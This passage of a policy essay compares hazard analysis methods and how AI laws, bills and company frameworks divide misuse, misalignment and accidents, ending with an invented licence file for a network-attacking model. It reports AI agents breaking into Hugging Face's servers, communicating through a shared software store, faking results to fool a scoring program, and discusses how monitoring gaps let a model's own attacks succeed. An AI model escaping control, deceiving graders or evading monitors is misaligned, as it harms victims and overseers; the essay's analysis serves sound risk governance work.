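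STPA may suit misaligned models better than methods based on probability, because a model that gives commands to a computer is already a controller in STPA's sense. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a possibly untrustworthy AI agent that a developer uses for its own research, so it covers misalignment but not hostile customers. But the table for the pump-room door suggests how an analyst could cover all three sources of harm. The command "cut off the agent's internet access" might fail because an engineer mistypes an address, an intruder has changed the settings, or the agent has found another way out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate through a shared store of software, and an analyst could have listed that route without predicting why agents would want it.

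### Whether the methods find more

Mylius concluded that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. This modest claim rests on one worked case without a comparison group. Mylius cites better evidence from ordinary software. In a trial at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to find defects. Google judged that fixing these defects beforehand would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the trial concerned the reliability of a service, and Google made the judgement with hindsight.

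*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, lists the lack of validation for risk models as one of the main problems. A flood model can be compared with past floods, but the catastrophes that AI might cause have not happened. There is also no agreement on which kind of risk model suits which risk. Analysts share a standard catalogue of attackers' methods for hacking, but they have neither a catalogue nor historical examples for loss of control over AI.

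The workshop paper also warns against treating the steps of an attack as independent, as most current models do. Suppose that an attack has four steps and that a model has an even chance of being capable of each. If the steps are independent, the chance that it can do all four is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or 1 in 16

But a model that is good at one step is likely to be good at the others. If the abilities always came together, the chance would be 1 in 2, eight times as high. Similarly, two pumps with the same defective part are likely to fail together. Estimating these links takes more data, however, and ten uncertain quantities have 45 pairs that might be linked.

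Nobody seems to have directly tested whether joint methods find more hazards in AI systems. Researchers could give several teams the same description of a test environment, ask some to analyse accidents, misuse and misalignment separately and others to analyse them together, and compare the results with a real incident. The Hugging Face break-in would be a good case if the teams had not heard of it. The experiment would cost little compared with training a frontier model, and it would also show how much time each method takes.

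### Long lists and limited time

Critics of joint methods object that, in practice, the lists get too long. A serious hazard far down a long list may get no more attention than one that nobody wrote down. An AI system with 30 important commands has 120 possible unsafe commands under STPA's four headings. If the analyst then considers error, a hostile person and the model itself as causes of each, there are 360 boxes to fill, some with several entries. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that STPA does not try to rank hazards. Murray and colleagues call the choice of scenarios in Wisakanto and colleagues' framework systematic but potentially overwhelming.

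Mylius replies that analysts can start with the worst losses and stop when they run out of time. This does not require estimating probabilities, and it keeps trivial problems from crowding out grave ones. But it does not help much in ranking unsafe commands that lead to the same loss, and dozens may lead to the worst one.

Another reply is that there are fewer remedies than hazards. Williams and colleagues point out that preventing one unsafe command can address several of its causes at once. An analyst can therefore rank measures by how many serious routes they block, much as an operator chooses which rooms to protect. This count is crude because it weights likely and far-fetched routes equally, but it favours measures that work against error, malice and misalignment alike.

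Murray and colleagues prefer to select a few representative scenarios and estimate those in detail. The estimates show which step is the bottleneck, and so where a safeguard would do the most good. But they cover only the chosen scenarios, so several experts at the 2026 workshop thought that many current methods give something like a lower limit on the risk.

How much this matters depends on how the analysis is used. Two risk models might put the yearly damage from hacking at $20 million and $200 million, yet both indicate that account checks would prevent more of it than filters. Jackson and colleagues regard such agreement as useful even when the totals differ, and a developer with money for one improvement could reasonably act on it. A regulator deciding whether an AI model's total risk is below a fixed limit could not rely on it, because a lower bound on the risk cannot show that the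 risk is acceptable.

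## How AI laws and company frameworks divide the hazards today

AI laws set out which harms a developer must consider and how severe those harms must be, but mostly leave the method to the developer. None requires fault trees, STPA or any other particular method. The main texts are a European code of practice, a California statute and a New York statute that takes effect in January 2027. Two proposed US federal laws would add a power to stop a model. Most of these texts put criminal use of a model and loss of control over it under one heading of severe risk, but accidents fit that heading much less well.

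### The European code

The EU's AI Act covers "systemic" risks from the most capable models, meaning roughly risks large enough to affect the EU's market or society as a whole. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to developers who don't sign. The code's Safety and Security chapter (*Code of Practice for GPAI*, 2025) covers the models themselves, not the products other companies build with them.

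Developers who sign agree to identify the risks, estimate how likely and severe they are, and add protection until the remaining risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that they must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- attacks on computer systems
- loss of control over the model
- harmful manipulation of people.

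The first two are mainly about misuse and the third is mainly about misalignment. Manipulation could involve either, since a fraudster might use a model to deceive people, or a model might deceive them to pursue its own goals.

Developers also have to look for other risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) mentions major accidents as one example. A developer therefore has to consider whether its model could cause a major accident, but the code does not require a specific assessment of accidents every time, as it does for loss of control.

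According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, developers looking for risks should consider what a model can do (its capabilities), what it tends to do (its propensities), and what tools and access it has (its affordances). This distinction allows one analysis to use different evidence for misuse and misalignment. A hostile user supplies the intention, so a model that can write a working attack is dangerous in that user's hands even if it would never attack anyone unprompted. For misalignment, the analyst also needs to know what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm.

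The code separates safety from security differently than the nuclear field does, although the chapter's title uses similar terms. Its safety measures include refusals and filters, so stopping a hostile user falls under safety. Its security measures protect the model's weights, including from insiders who might copy or sabotage them, and the code counts the model itself as one of those insiders.

The code sets no numerical threshold for deaths or damage. Developers define their own levels of risk and explain which they consider acceptable. The duty to report serious incidents covers much smaller harms than the risk analysis does, because a single death to which the model contributed can be enough to require a report.

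Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer if it doesn't comply.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's notice. New York first passed a rather different law, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states' statutes now use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks.

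A catastrophic risk, in both states, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model also has to be doing one of three things:

1. giving expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
2. acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
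3. evading the control of its developer or user.

Helping with weapons is misuse, and evading control is usually misalignment. Unsupervised conduct can be either, because a criminal may launch an agent and leave it to work, or an agent may attack someone on its own. The definition is easier to apply because it covers both cases without requiring anyone to determine what the model intended.

However, the definition leaves a gap for cyberattacks that people supervise. In the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, people made some of the important decisions. If a similar campaign caused $2 billion in damage, the developer could argue that the conduct was not unsupervised because humans were overseeing it. The item on weapons would not apply either, because it does not mention cyberattacks.

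Accidents are a larger gap. Suppose an agent that maintains a hospital group's software deletes patients' drug records by mistake, and 60 people die from receiving the wrong medicine. The harm is above the threshold, but the agent has not helped with a weapon or evaded control, and a technician who made the same honest mistake would not have committed murder or assault. So the incident seems to fall outside the definition. A bridge collapse caused by an engineer trusting a model's wrong calculation would fall outside it for the same reason.

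The words "single incident" also matter. If criminals used a model to commit 10,000 separate frauds costing $200,000 each, the total damage would be $2 billion:

10,000 × $200,000 = $2 billion

Each fraud would still be far below the threshold. A developer could study such frauds voluntarily, but the definition gives it a reason to focus on one large attack.

Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and neither lets the state block a model. California places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). These developers must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, test models against them and reduce the risk. The framework covers protection of the model's weights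 as a separate item. In California, developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the California Legislature.

New York and California both removed the words "safety and security" from the name of the required document. New York's original law called it a "safety and security protocol", and the amended law calls it a "frontier AI framework" (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). California had made the same change while drafting its law. A California State Assembly analysis also records that legislators merged "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm.

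That last change would affect a case like the Hugging Face break-in. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists New York's critical safety incidents. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in caused neither. A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents did fake results, but mostly to fool a scoring program, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that program counts as part of the developer's controls.

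### The main federal bill

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan are the lead sponsors of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), they introduced it on 23 July 2026, ten days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access, and the House referred it to two committees. If Congress passed it, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties of their own on AI developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California and New York laws, and one from Illinois, as targets of this provision.

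The bill keeps the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the same three kinds of conduct, but it counts giving someone help with a "cyber weapon" alongside help with a biological or nuclear one. This probably closes the gap for cyberattacks that people supervise. The hospital accident and the 10,000 frauds would still fall outside the definition.

Duties increase with the size of the developer, measured over the previous three years:

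| Developer | Size | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework, pass on summaries of the risks of internal use, and hire an auditor every year |
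| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The bill's list of reportable incidents is broader than New York's. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control both count even if nobody is hurt, so a developer would probably have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The bill does not define loss of control.

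The framework uses one assessment for every kind of catastrophic risk. The developer checks whether each model has a capability that could pose such a risk, then decides whether to release the model and whether to use it internally. The framework lists protection of the weights separately, as the state laws do.

The licences in the bill are for the organisations that check developers, not for models. Applicants have to describe their tests and methods and show that they are independent of the AI industry. A licensed organisation may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists but remains responsible for the whole. One firm could therefore study hostile users and another misalignment, while a single organisation signs the report. The Department of Commerce could also form panels of experts on particular risks to advise it about the licences.

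The developer must give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier's report must describe anything that materially limited that access.

The verifier has to judge whether the developer's protection is good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Both the probability and the size of each count. This test treats misuse and misalignment together, even if different specialists analyse them. Suppose that a model's expected benefits are worth $10 billion a year, and that the expected damage is $6 billion from misuse and another $6 billion from misalignment. The benefits are larger than either risk alone, but the model fails the test:

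$6 billion + $6 billion = $12 billion, which is more than $10 billion

Two separate reports, each comparing one risk with all the benefits, would both have passed the model. The bill does not explain how to estimate these figures, which is much harder than adding them. A verifier would need some idea of how often people will attempt attacks and how often a model will turn against its developer. The comparison also allows a very useful model to carry a risk that would be unacceptable in a less useful one. Nuclear regulators are much less flexible, since a plant has to withstand its design basis accidents however much electricity it produces.

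### Who could stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement only has to give the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the developer pays a fee. Because the statement contains no hazard analysis, this requirement is closer to registering a company than to licensing a reactor.

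A later section of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. A verifier that decided a model posed such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

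The Secretary must set out the facts behind a final order in writing. If the Secretary has already published methods for assessing the risk, the finding must include a technical assessment that uses them. If the developer challenges the order, the Secretary bears the burden of justifying it. Under the bill, a developer may release a model that nobody has shown to be safe, unless the government shows that it is imminently dangerous. An applicant for a nuclear licence, by contrast, must make its case before the plant can operate.

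An order can be narrower than a ban, applying to certain users, purposes or channels of access, or depending on whether particular protections are in place. For example, the Secretary might let hospitals keep using a model but cut off its access to the open internet. The Secretary could use the same kind of order to respond to hostile users or to a misaligned model.

In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models because of the Hugging Face incident, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). As introduced, the bill requires developers to secure weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. That requirement would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which broke into another company's servers without transferring their own weights.

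Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the conditions for blocking a model. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Misuse and misalignment thus share one threshold here too, but the list omits accidents and chemical and nuclear weapons.

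Evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce instead of obtaining a licence. The companies they evaluate could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. A federal judge, rather than an agency, would have the power to stop the model, according to the computer security newsletter *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

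Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic defended its proposals as sensible policies but promised to revise the draft. Hashim's comparison is well founded on who decides. A judge who has to find an imminent risk relies on others to gather the evidence, and evaluators who need no licence may be less able to supply it.

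Other bills would give the government different powers. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. As introduced in 2025, their bill would bar developers outside the programme from releasing an advanced model, which is closer to a licence than anything in the FRONTIER Act. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a proposal to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, the Speaker of the House signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and none of these bills seems to have become law since.

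### Company frameworks

The state laws require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so each company's division of the hazards has some legal force. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 all divide the hazards differently. The companies revise these documents often, and later versions may differ in detail.

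OpenAI's framework starts with capabilities that could cause severe harm, whoever uses them. It tracks capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the state laws' thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

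The framework uses one analysis of what the model can do, then calls for separate evidence of protection against malicious users and against a misaligned model. For malicious users, OpenAI might show that the model's protections withstand attempts to bypass them, that monitoring catches misuse, or that only trusted customers have access. For a misaligned model, it might show that the model cannot carry out the harm by itself, that it reliably follows instructions, or that the people and programs overseeing it would catch it.

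Google DeepMind separates the hazards earlier, when it sets the thresholds. It has levels for misuse, covering weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and separate levels for a model's ability to speed up AI research. Its approach to misalignment is more tentative and is based on whether a model could understand its situation and evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. The IAEA's definition of an insider likewise depends on what a person could do. For misalignment, DeepMind also proposes a different protection, automated monitoring of the model's reasoning, which reveals little about whether a hostile customer can get round a filter.

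Anthropic has thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, for automated research, and for models that have opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. The weapons threshold mainly calls for evidence that misuse safeguards and model security would hold against determined people. The sabotage threshold calls for an argument about the model's own conduct, drawing on tests of its behaviour and monitoring of its work. The company brings the results together in regular risk reports, so readers can compare the risks, although the evidence for each is quite different.

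None of the three frameworks has a threshold specifically for accidents. Testing whether a model can write an attack, or whether it will sabotage its developer, is a poor guide to how often it will mistake live records for test data. Developers test for such errors anyway because customers want reliable models, but they do so outside these frameworks, and the frameworks would not require a pause or extra protection after a poor result.

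### What the texts cover and what they miss

| Text | Misuse | Misalignment | Accidents | Model security | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Always assessed | Always assessed, as loss of control | Major accidents, if the developer identifies the risk | Separate commitment | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| SB 53 and RAISE | In the shared definition | In the shared definition | Not covered | Separate item in the framework | Nobody under these laws |
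| FRONTIER Act (bill) | In the shared definition, including cyber weapons | In the shared definition | Not covered | Separate item in the framework | Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Biological weapons and cyberattacks | Evading the developer's controls | Not covered | Not among the listed risks | A federal judge |
| OpenAI's framework | Shared capability thresholds, own evidence | Shared capability thresholds, own evidence | No threshold | Separate controls | The company |
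| Google DeepMind's framework | Own thresholds | Own, more tentative thresholds | No threshold | Level depends on capability | The company |
| Anthropic's framework | Own thresholds | Own threshold, for sabotage | No threshold | Part of the protection against misuse | The company |

Most of these texts leave out accidents for two reasons. Many accidents are too small, such as a deleted database that costs one firm $5 million. Others, such as the one involving the hospital's drug records, are large enough but involve none of the listed kinds of conduct. Lowering the threshold, say from 50 people harmed to five, would help only with the small accidents, because the law would still leave out honest mistakes.

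Other laws partly cover such cases. A hospital could sue its supplier, and a medical regulator might have authority over the software. The FRONTIER Act would leave laws of general application in place. But lawsuits come after the harm, and a hospital regulator oversees only hospitals' use of a model. If the same model made the same mistake in banks and power companies, none of the US laws or bills would require any body to compile the cases.

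Smaller developers are another omission. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

None of the texts appears to have an equivalent of the American rule that nuclear plants must check for conflicts between safety and security before making a change. The closest provision is in the FRONTIER Act, which requires a verifier to report within seven days if it determines that changes to a model have invalidated its earlier findings. The verifier does not have to check, before the change, whether a measure against one hazard would weaken protection against another.

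The bill also requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the model is "deployed", and giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. A developer could therefore give evaluators a model with misuse safeguards off and internet access on, as in the UK test of Claude Mythos 5, without having to file a new report.

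## One hazard analysis or several in an AI licence

Today's laws and company frameworks mostly let developers decide how to analyse a model's hazards, so a licensing authority would have no ready-made method to adopt. Researchers have argued for several years about whether to keep AI safety and AI security apart. Few had licensing in mind, but an authority would face much the same choice. The researchers agree more than their papers' titles suggest, and differ mainly over how early to bring the two subjects together.

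### What researchers have proposed

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people who manage AI risks should explicitly consider both safety and security, whichever definitions they prefer. It warns that people who blur the two tend to neglect one. For example, a 2023 technical report on one of Meta's Llama models uses the word "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, never about the security of AI.

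A word count proves little, because writers can discuss attacks without using the word "security". Qi and colleagues give a better example from medical devices. American manufacturers already had to manage risks under quality rules, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress legislated on it in 2022. Security work can also neglect accidents. A team that thinks only about determined attackers may drop a simple filter because such attackers can get round it, even though it would have prevented many accidents.

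Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent and argue that strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. A self-driving car may drive well and still be easy to hack, and a medical system may keep its records secret and still give biased diagnoses. But they use the distinction mainly to choose the right tools, and they want developers to manage both kinds of risk within one framework, using mixed teams and tests that look for both kinds of failure.

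Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes alignment, safety and security. Alignment concerns whether a system does what people want of it, which engineers would call a requirement. Safety concerns whether the system harms people or its surroundings, even when it works as its makers intended. For instance, a self-driving car is required to move into the correct lane before a turn, but a safety rule forbids it to do so in a way that makes other drivers brake or swerve hard. Security concerns whether something in the surroundings can harm the system. Khlaaf still thinks a safety assessment can often include the analysis of threats, because a threat can be one kind of hazard.

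Some companies go further towards treating safety and security together. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) define the safety of AI agents as minimising harm, whether from misalignment, misuse or error. They use "safety" and "security" interchangeably because a security fault in one component can end up harming a person. For example, a web page with hidden instructions might lead an agent to transfer its user's money. However, the test data they published are in two parts, one on security attacks and one on unsafe content, from separate experiments.

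The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) likewise treats safety and security as complementary parts of one risk framework. Ghosh and colleagues work for NVIDIA and Lakera, which, like Cisco, sell AI or security products. Suppliers have a commercial reason to prefer a single framework that one product can serve, though this does not make the framework wrong.

In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Xingyu Zhao (2026) of Wuhan University argues that safety and security can be distinguished even though they are intertwined, just as doctors distinguish causes, symptoms and treatments, which are also intertwined. In Zhao's view, analysts have to separate the two concepts before they can study how one affects the other.

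### Arguments for joining

The same capability can enable harm through misuse, theft or loss of control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides loss of control into a misaligned motive, a capability that enables harm, and evasion of monitoring. Misuse needs the same capability. A model that can break into a hospital's network can do so for a criminal with an account, for a thief who has copied its weights, or without anyone asking. If separate teams analysed these three cases, they might each test the capability and reach different conclusions.

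The developer can give every team the same capability results, but each team has to draw its own conclusions about risk. To assess the risk that a model attacks without being asked, analysts also need to know how often it would do so and whether anyone would notice, which takes different tests. Testers measure capability by telling the model plainly to attack and giving it as much help as they can. To find out what it would do unasked, they need a scenario that the model treats as ordinary work.

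Another reason to combine the analyses is that nobody may know the cause when harm begins. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous system of AI agents, but Cyber Daily reported that the company did not yet know which model they were using. According to Willison, OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own. Until then, an outsider could not tell whether a criminal had sent them. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

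This is a strong argument for a joint emergency plan, but a weaker one for analysing the hazards together beforehand. Many defences are the same for accidents and misuse. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating the computers that run code, giving each account as little access as possible, using passwords and keys that soon expire, and watching for odd behaviour by automated accounts. But the cause still affects how the attack can be ended. Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* notes that the victim could not tell whether the model was hosted by a company or had public weights. A company can cut off access to a model on its own servers, which is impossible once a criminal is running a copy on their own computer.

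A third argument is that safety and security measures interact. Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have dealt with every hazardous situation on their list. An attacker who can install a false software update could change how readily the car reacts to what its sensors detect, and the claim would no longer hold. A reviewer who considers only safety may check whether the list is complete but not how the car checks its updates. Measures can also weaken each other directly. Qi and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

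Someone therefore has to look at both subjects, but not necessarily in one merged analysis. In *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, Johnson and Kelly (2019) propose that specialists work separately and exchange agreed information at agreed points. They object to some joint methods because these need all the experts in one room, and security teams are often too small to attend every meeting. Security updates may also arrive faster than anyone can redo a combined analysis.

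The best argument against dividing the analysis in two is that misalignment fits neither half. Lin and colleagues put it under safety, while Khlaaf treats alignment as a requirement and explicitly excludes it from safety. Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that what company frameworks call safety is closer to security, because the frameworks are meant to keep the model inside a boundary that the developer has drawn. If careful writers classify misalignment in three different ways, developers and regulators would probably disagree about it too, and it might be left out of both analyses.

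A third file for misalignment alone would settle who is responsible for it, but would not deal with mixed cases, such as a model that recruits a criminal to copy its weights. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah and colleagues expect developers to address these cases with measures from each area involved. Combining these measures is much easier if all the files use the same names for the same outcomes and safeguards.

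### Arguments for dividing

As in the nuclear case, analysts need different methods to estimate the likelihood of accidents and attacks. Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that happens by chance one time in a million may happen every time for an attacker who controls what triggers it. Khlaaf regards estimating the likelihood of even accidents as an unsolved problem, because engineers design how a model learns but not what it learns.

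This is a good reason to estimate likelihoods separately, but not to separate the whole analysis. A hospital without a working network faces much the same problems whoever or whatever stopped it, so analysts can study those consequences once, without knowing how often any source would cause them.

Secrecy is another reason to divide the analysis. An intelligence agency may know which groups are trying to steal a model's weights, and it will not want to share this with everyone who studies the model's mistakes. Johnson and Kelly add that a transparent safety argument can reveal a system's weaknesses to attackers. But nuclear operators work from a design basis threat without seeing all the intelligence behind it, and an AI developer could work from a similar statement. Developers also collect their own information about threats. Anthropic, for instance, detected the 2025 espionage campaign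 on its own service. Secrecy therefore justifies restricting certain documents, and perhaps one whole study, but not the description of the system or of the harm.

Safety and security also require different skills. Johnson and Kelly doubt that a specialist in one field can judge how a decision affects the other, partly because people who know little about a subject tend to overrate their understanding of it. Separate studies let specialists judge matters in their own field, but a decision that affects both fields still requires expertise in both.

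Liability may differ too. Qi and colleagues suggest that, under American law, a company that released a model without safeguards could be liable for the harm it caused. A company that followed best practice might escape liability if a user deliberately got round the safeguards, because this could break the causal link. A developer might therefore want separate records of how it guards against its own errors and against hostile users.

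However, a licensing authority decides whether protection is adequate before any harm occurs, whereas courts assign liability afterwards. The legal distinction also gives little guidance on misalignment, where no hostile user comes between the developer and the harm. Singhal would trace responsibility back to the people who produced the training data, ranked the model's answers, wrote its principles and set its testing thresholds. An authority could require one hazard analysis or several without settling who is responsible.

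The last argument for separate analyses is that a single merged score can hide a weakness that an attacker would choose to exploit. Johnson and Kelly reject a single measure of safety and security risk because it discards too much information about uncertainty. This objection to a merged score is sound, but a developer can analyse hazards together and still report the results separately, as a numerical example shows.

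### An illustrative licence file

Suppose that a developer applies for a licence to release a model that can break into computer networks. The model, the harm and all the figures here are invented. The harm is that a hospital group's network stops working for five days, so that its hospitals cancel operations and turn ambulances away. It could come about in three ways:

- A hostile customer opens an account, claims to be testing the hospital group's security, and asks the model for help in small steps.
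- A thief copies the model's weights and runs the attack on other computers, where the developer has no filters and cannot watch.
- During an internal test, the model finds a way onto the internet and attacks the hospital group because its network contains something useful for the task.

The developer estimates what share of serious attempts each safeguard would stop. For the thief, an attempt begins once the weights are already stolen.

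| Safeguard | Hostile customer | Thief with the weights | Model's own action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| The developer's live monitoring | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| The hospital group's own defences | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Attempts that get past everything | 2% | 40% | 7.2% |

If the safeguards work independently, the last row is the product of the shares that each one lets through:

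Hostile customer: 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02

Thief: 1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.4

Model's own action: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072

The general pattern is realistic, though the numbers are not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that models with public weights lack effective safeguards against misuse. A stolen model would lack them too. The paper also finds that the most capable closed models remain vulnerable to attempts to get round their protections. The hospital group's defences get the same figure in each column because SANS Internet Storm Center argued that the moves in the Hugging Face attack were familiar, whether a human or a model was making them.

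Independence is the most doubtful assumption. A customer who is good at making an attack look harmless may get past both the filters and the people monitoring the account. If everyone who got past the filters also got past the monitoring, the success rate would be 4 per cent, twice the figure in the table.

#### One averaged score

The developer could report the average share of attempts that the safeguards stop:

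(98% + 60% + 92.8%) / 3 = 83.6%

If the authority requires 80 per cent, the model passes, although a thief with the weights would succeed two times in five. Weighting the average by the expected number of attempts makes the result look better still. Suppose that the developer expects 980 attempts by customers, ten by thieves and ten by the model itself. The expected number of successes is:

(980 × 0.02) + (10 × 0.4) + (10 × 0.072) ≈ 24

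The safeguards now appear to stop 97.6 per cent of attempts. This would be a fair summary if the proportions never changed, but attackers can change their route. If a stolen copy goes on sale and 100 of the customers' attempts move to it, the expected number becomes:

(880 × 0.02) + (110 × 0.4) + (10 × 0.072) ≈ 62

Successful attacks have more than doubled, although no safeguard has become weaker and nobody has made an extra attempt.

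#### Separate files

With three separate files, the authority would see 2, 40 and 7.2 per cent. It would immediately ask how well the developer protects the weights, since little else protects the hospital group from a thief. Separate files are much better than an average for prompting that question.

They show less clearly that the results for all three routes depend on the hospital group's defences. If the group fell behind with repairs and its defences stopped only 20 per cent of attempts, every figure in the last row would double. If the developer gave hospitals early access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws, and the group's defences then stopped 80 per cent, every figure would halve. The misuse team could also halve the figure for customers by improving the filters from 90 to 95 per cent. It might prefer to do that, because its own file would leave out the benefit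 of early access against thieves and the model itself.

Separate teams could also miss a link between safeguards. Suppose that the monitoring staff rely on alerts from the filters, and that testers switch the filters off for a week to measure what the model can do. The misuse team has no objection, because no customers are involved. The misalignment team expected the filters to stop only 10 per cent of the model's own attempts, so it has no objection either. But without the alerts, monitoring stops 20 per cent of those attempts instead of 80:

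1 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32

The chance that an attempt by the model succeeds has risen from 7.2 to 32 per cent. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that such a link can matter in practice. OpenAI concluded that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. Detection alone would not have stopped the agents, but it might have alerted somebody during the attack.

#### A shared analysis of consequences

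In the third arrangement, one team writes a shared description of the network failure and its effects, and specialists study each source separately. The authority still sees the three figures of 2, 40 and 7.2 per cent. If the developer lists the safeguards in one place and records what each relies on, the authority also sees that all three figures depend on the hospitals' defences.

A common description also prevents false comparisons. Suppose the misuse team puts the damage at $300 million and the misalignment team puts it at $100 million. Misuse would appear to be three times as harmful only because the misuse team counted cancelled operations and the other team didn't.

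The consequences will sometimes differ, however. A criminal who wants a ransom may lock the hospitals' data and later unlock it, while a hostile state may destroy the backups too. So the shared analysis should describe several versions of the failure. Analysts can then use the separate studies to judge which version each source would probably cause.

| Arrangement | What the authority would learn | What it could easily miss |
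|---|---|---|
| One averaged score | 83.6% of attempts stopped | The thief's 40% success rate |
| Three separate files | The success rate for each source | Shared dependence on the hospitals, and the link between filters and monitoring |
| Shared consequences, separate sources | The success rate for each source, and what the sources have in common | An outcome or link that the shared part leaves out |

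### How a shared core would work

The third arrangement is the most promising basis for a licence. It resembles Johnson and Kelly's proposal, but goes further by giving the specialists some common documents as well as points at which to exchange information. The shared core would contain:

- a description of the model, its tools and access, and the conditions in which the licence allows people to use it
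- the harmful outcomes to prevent, with one estimate of the consequences of each
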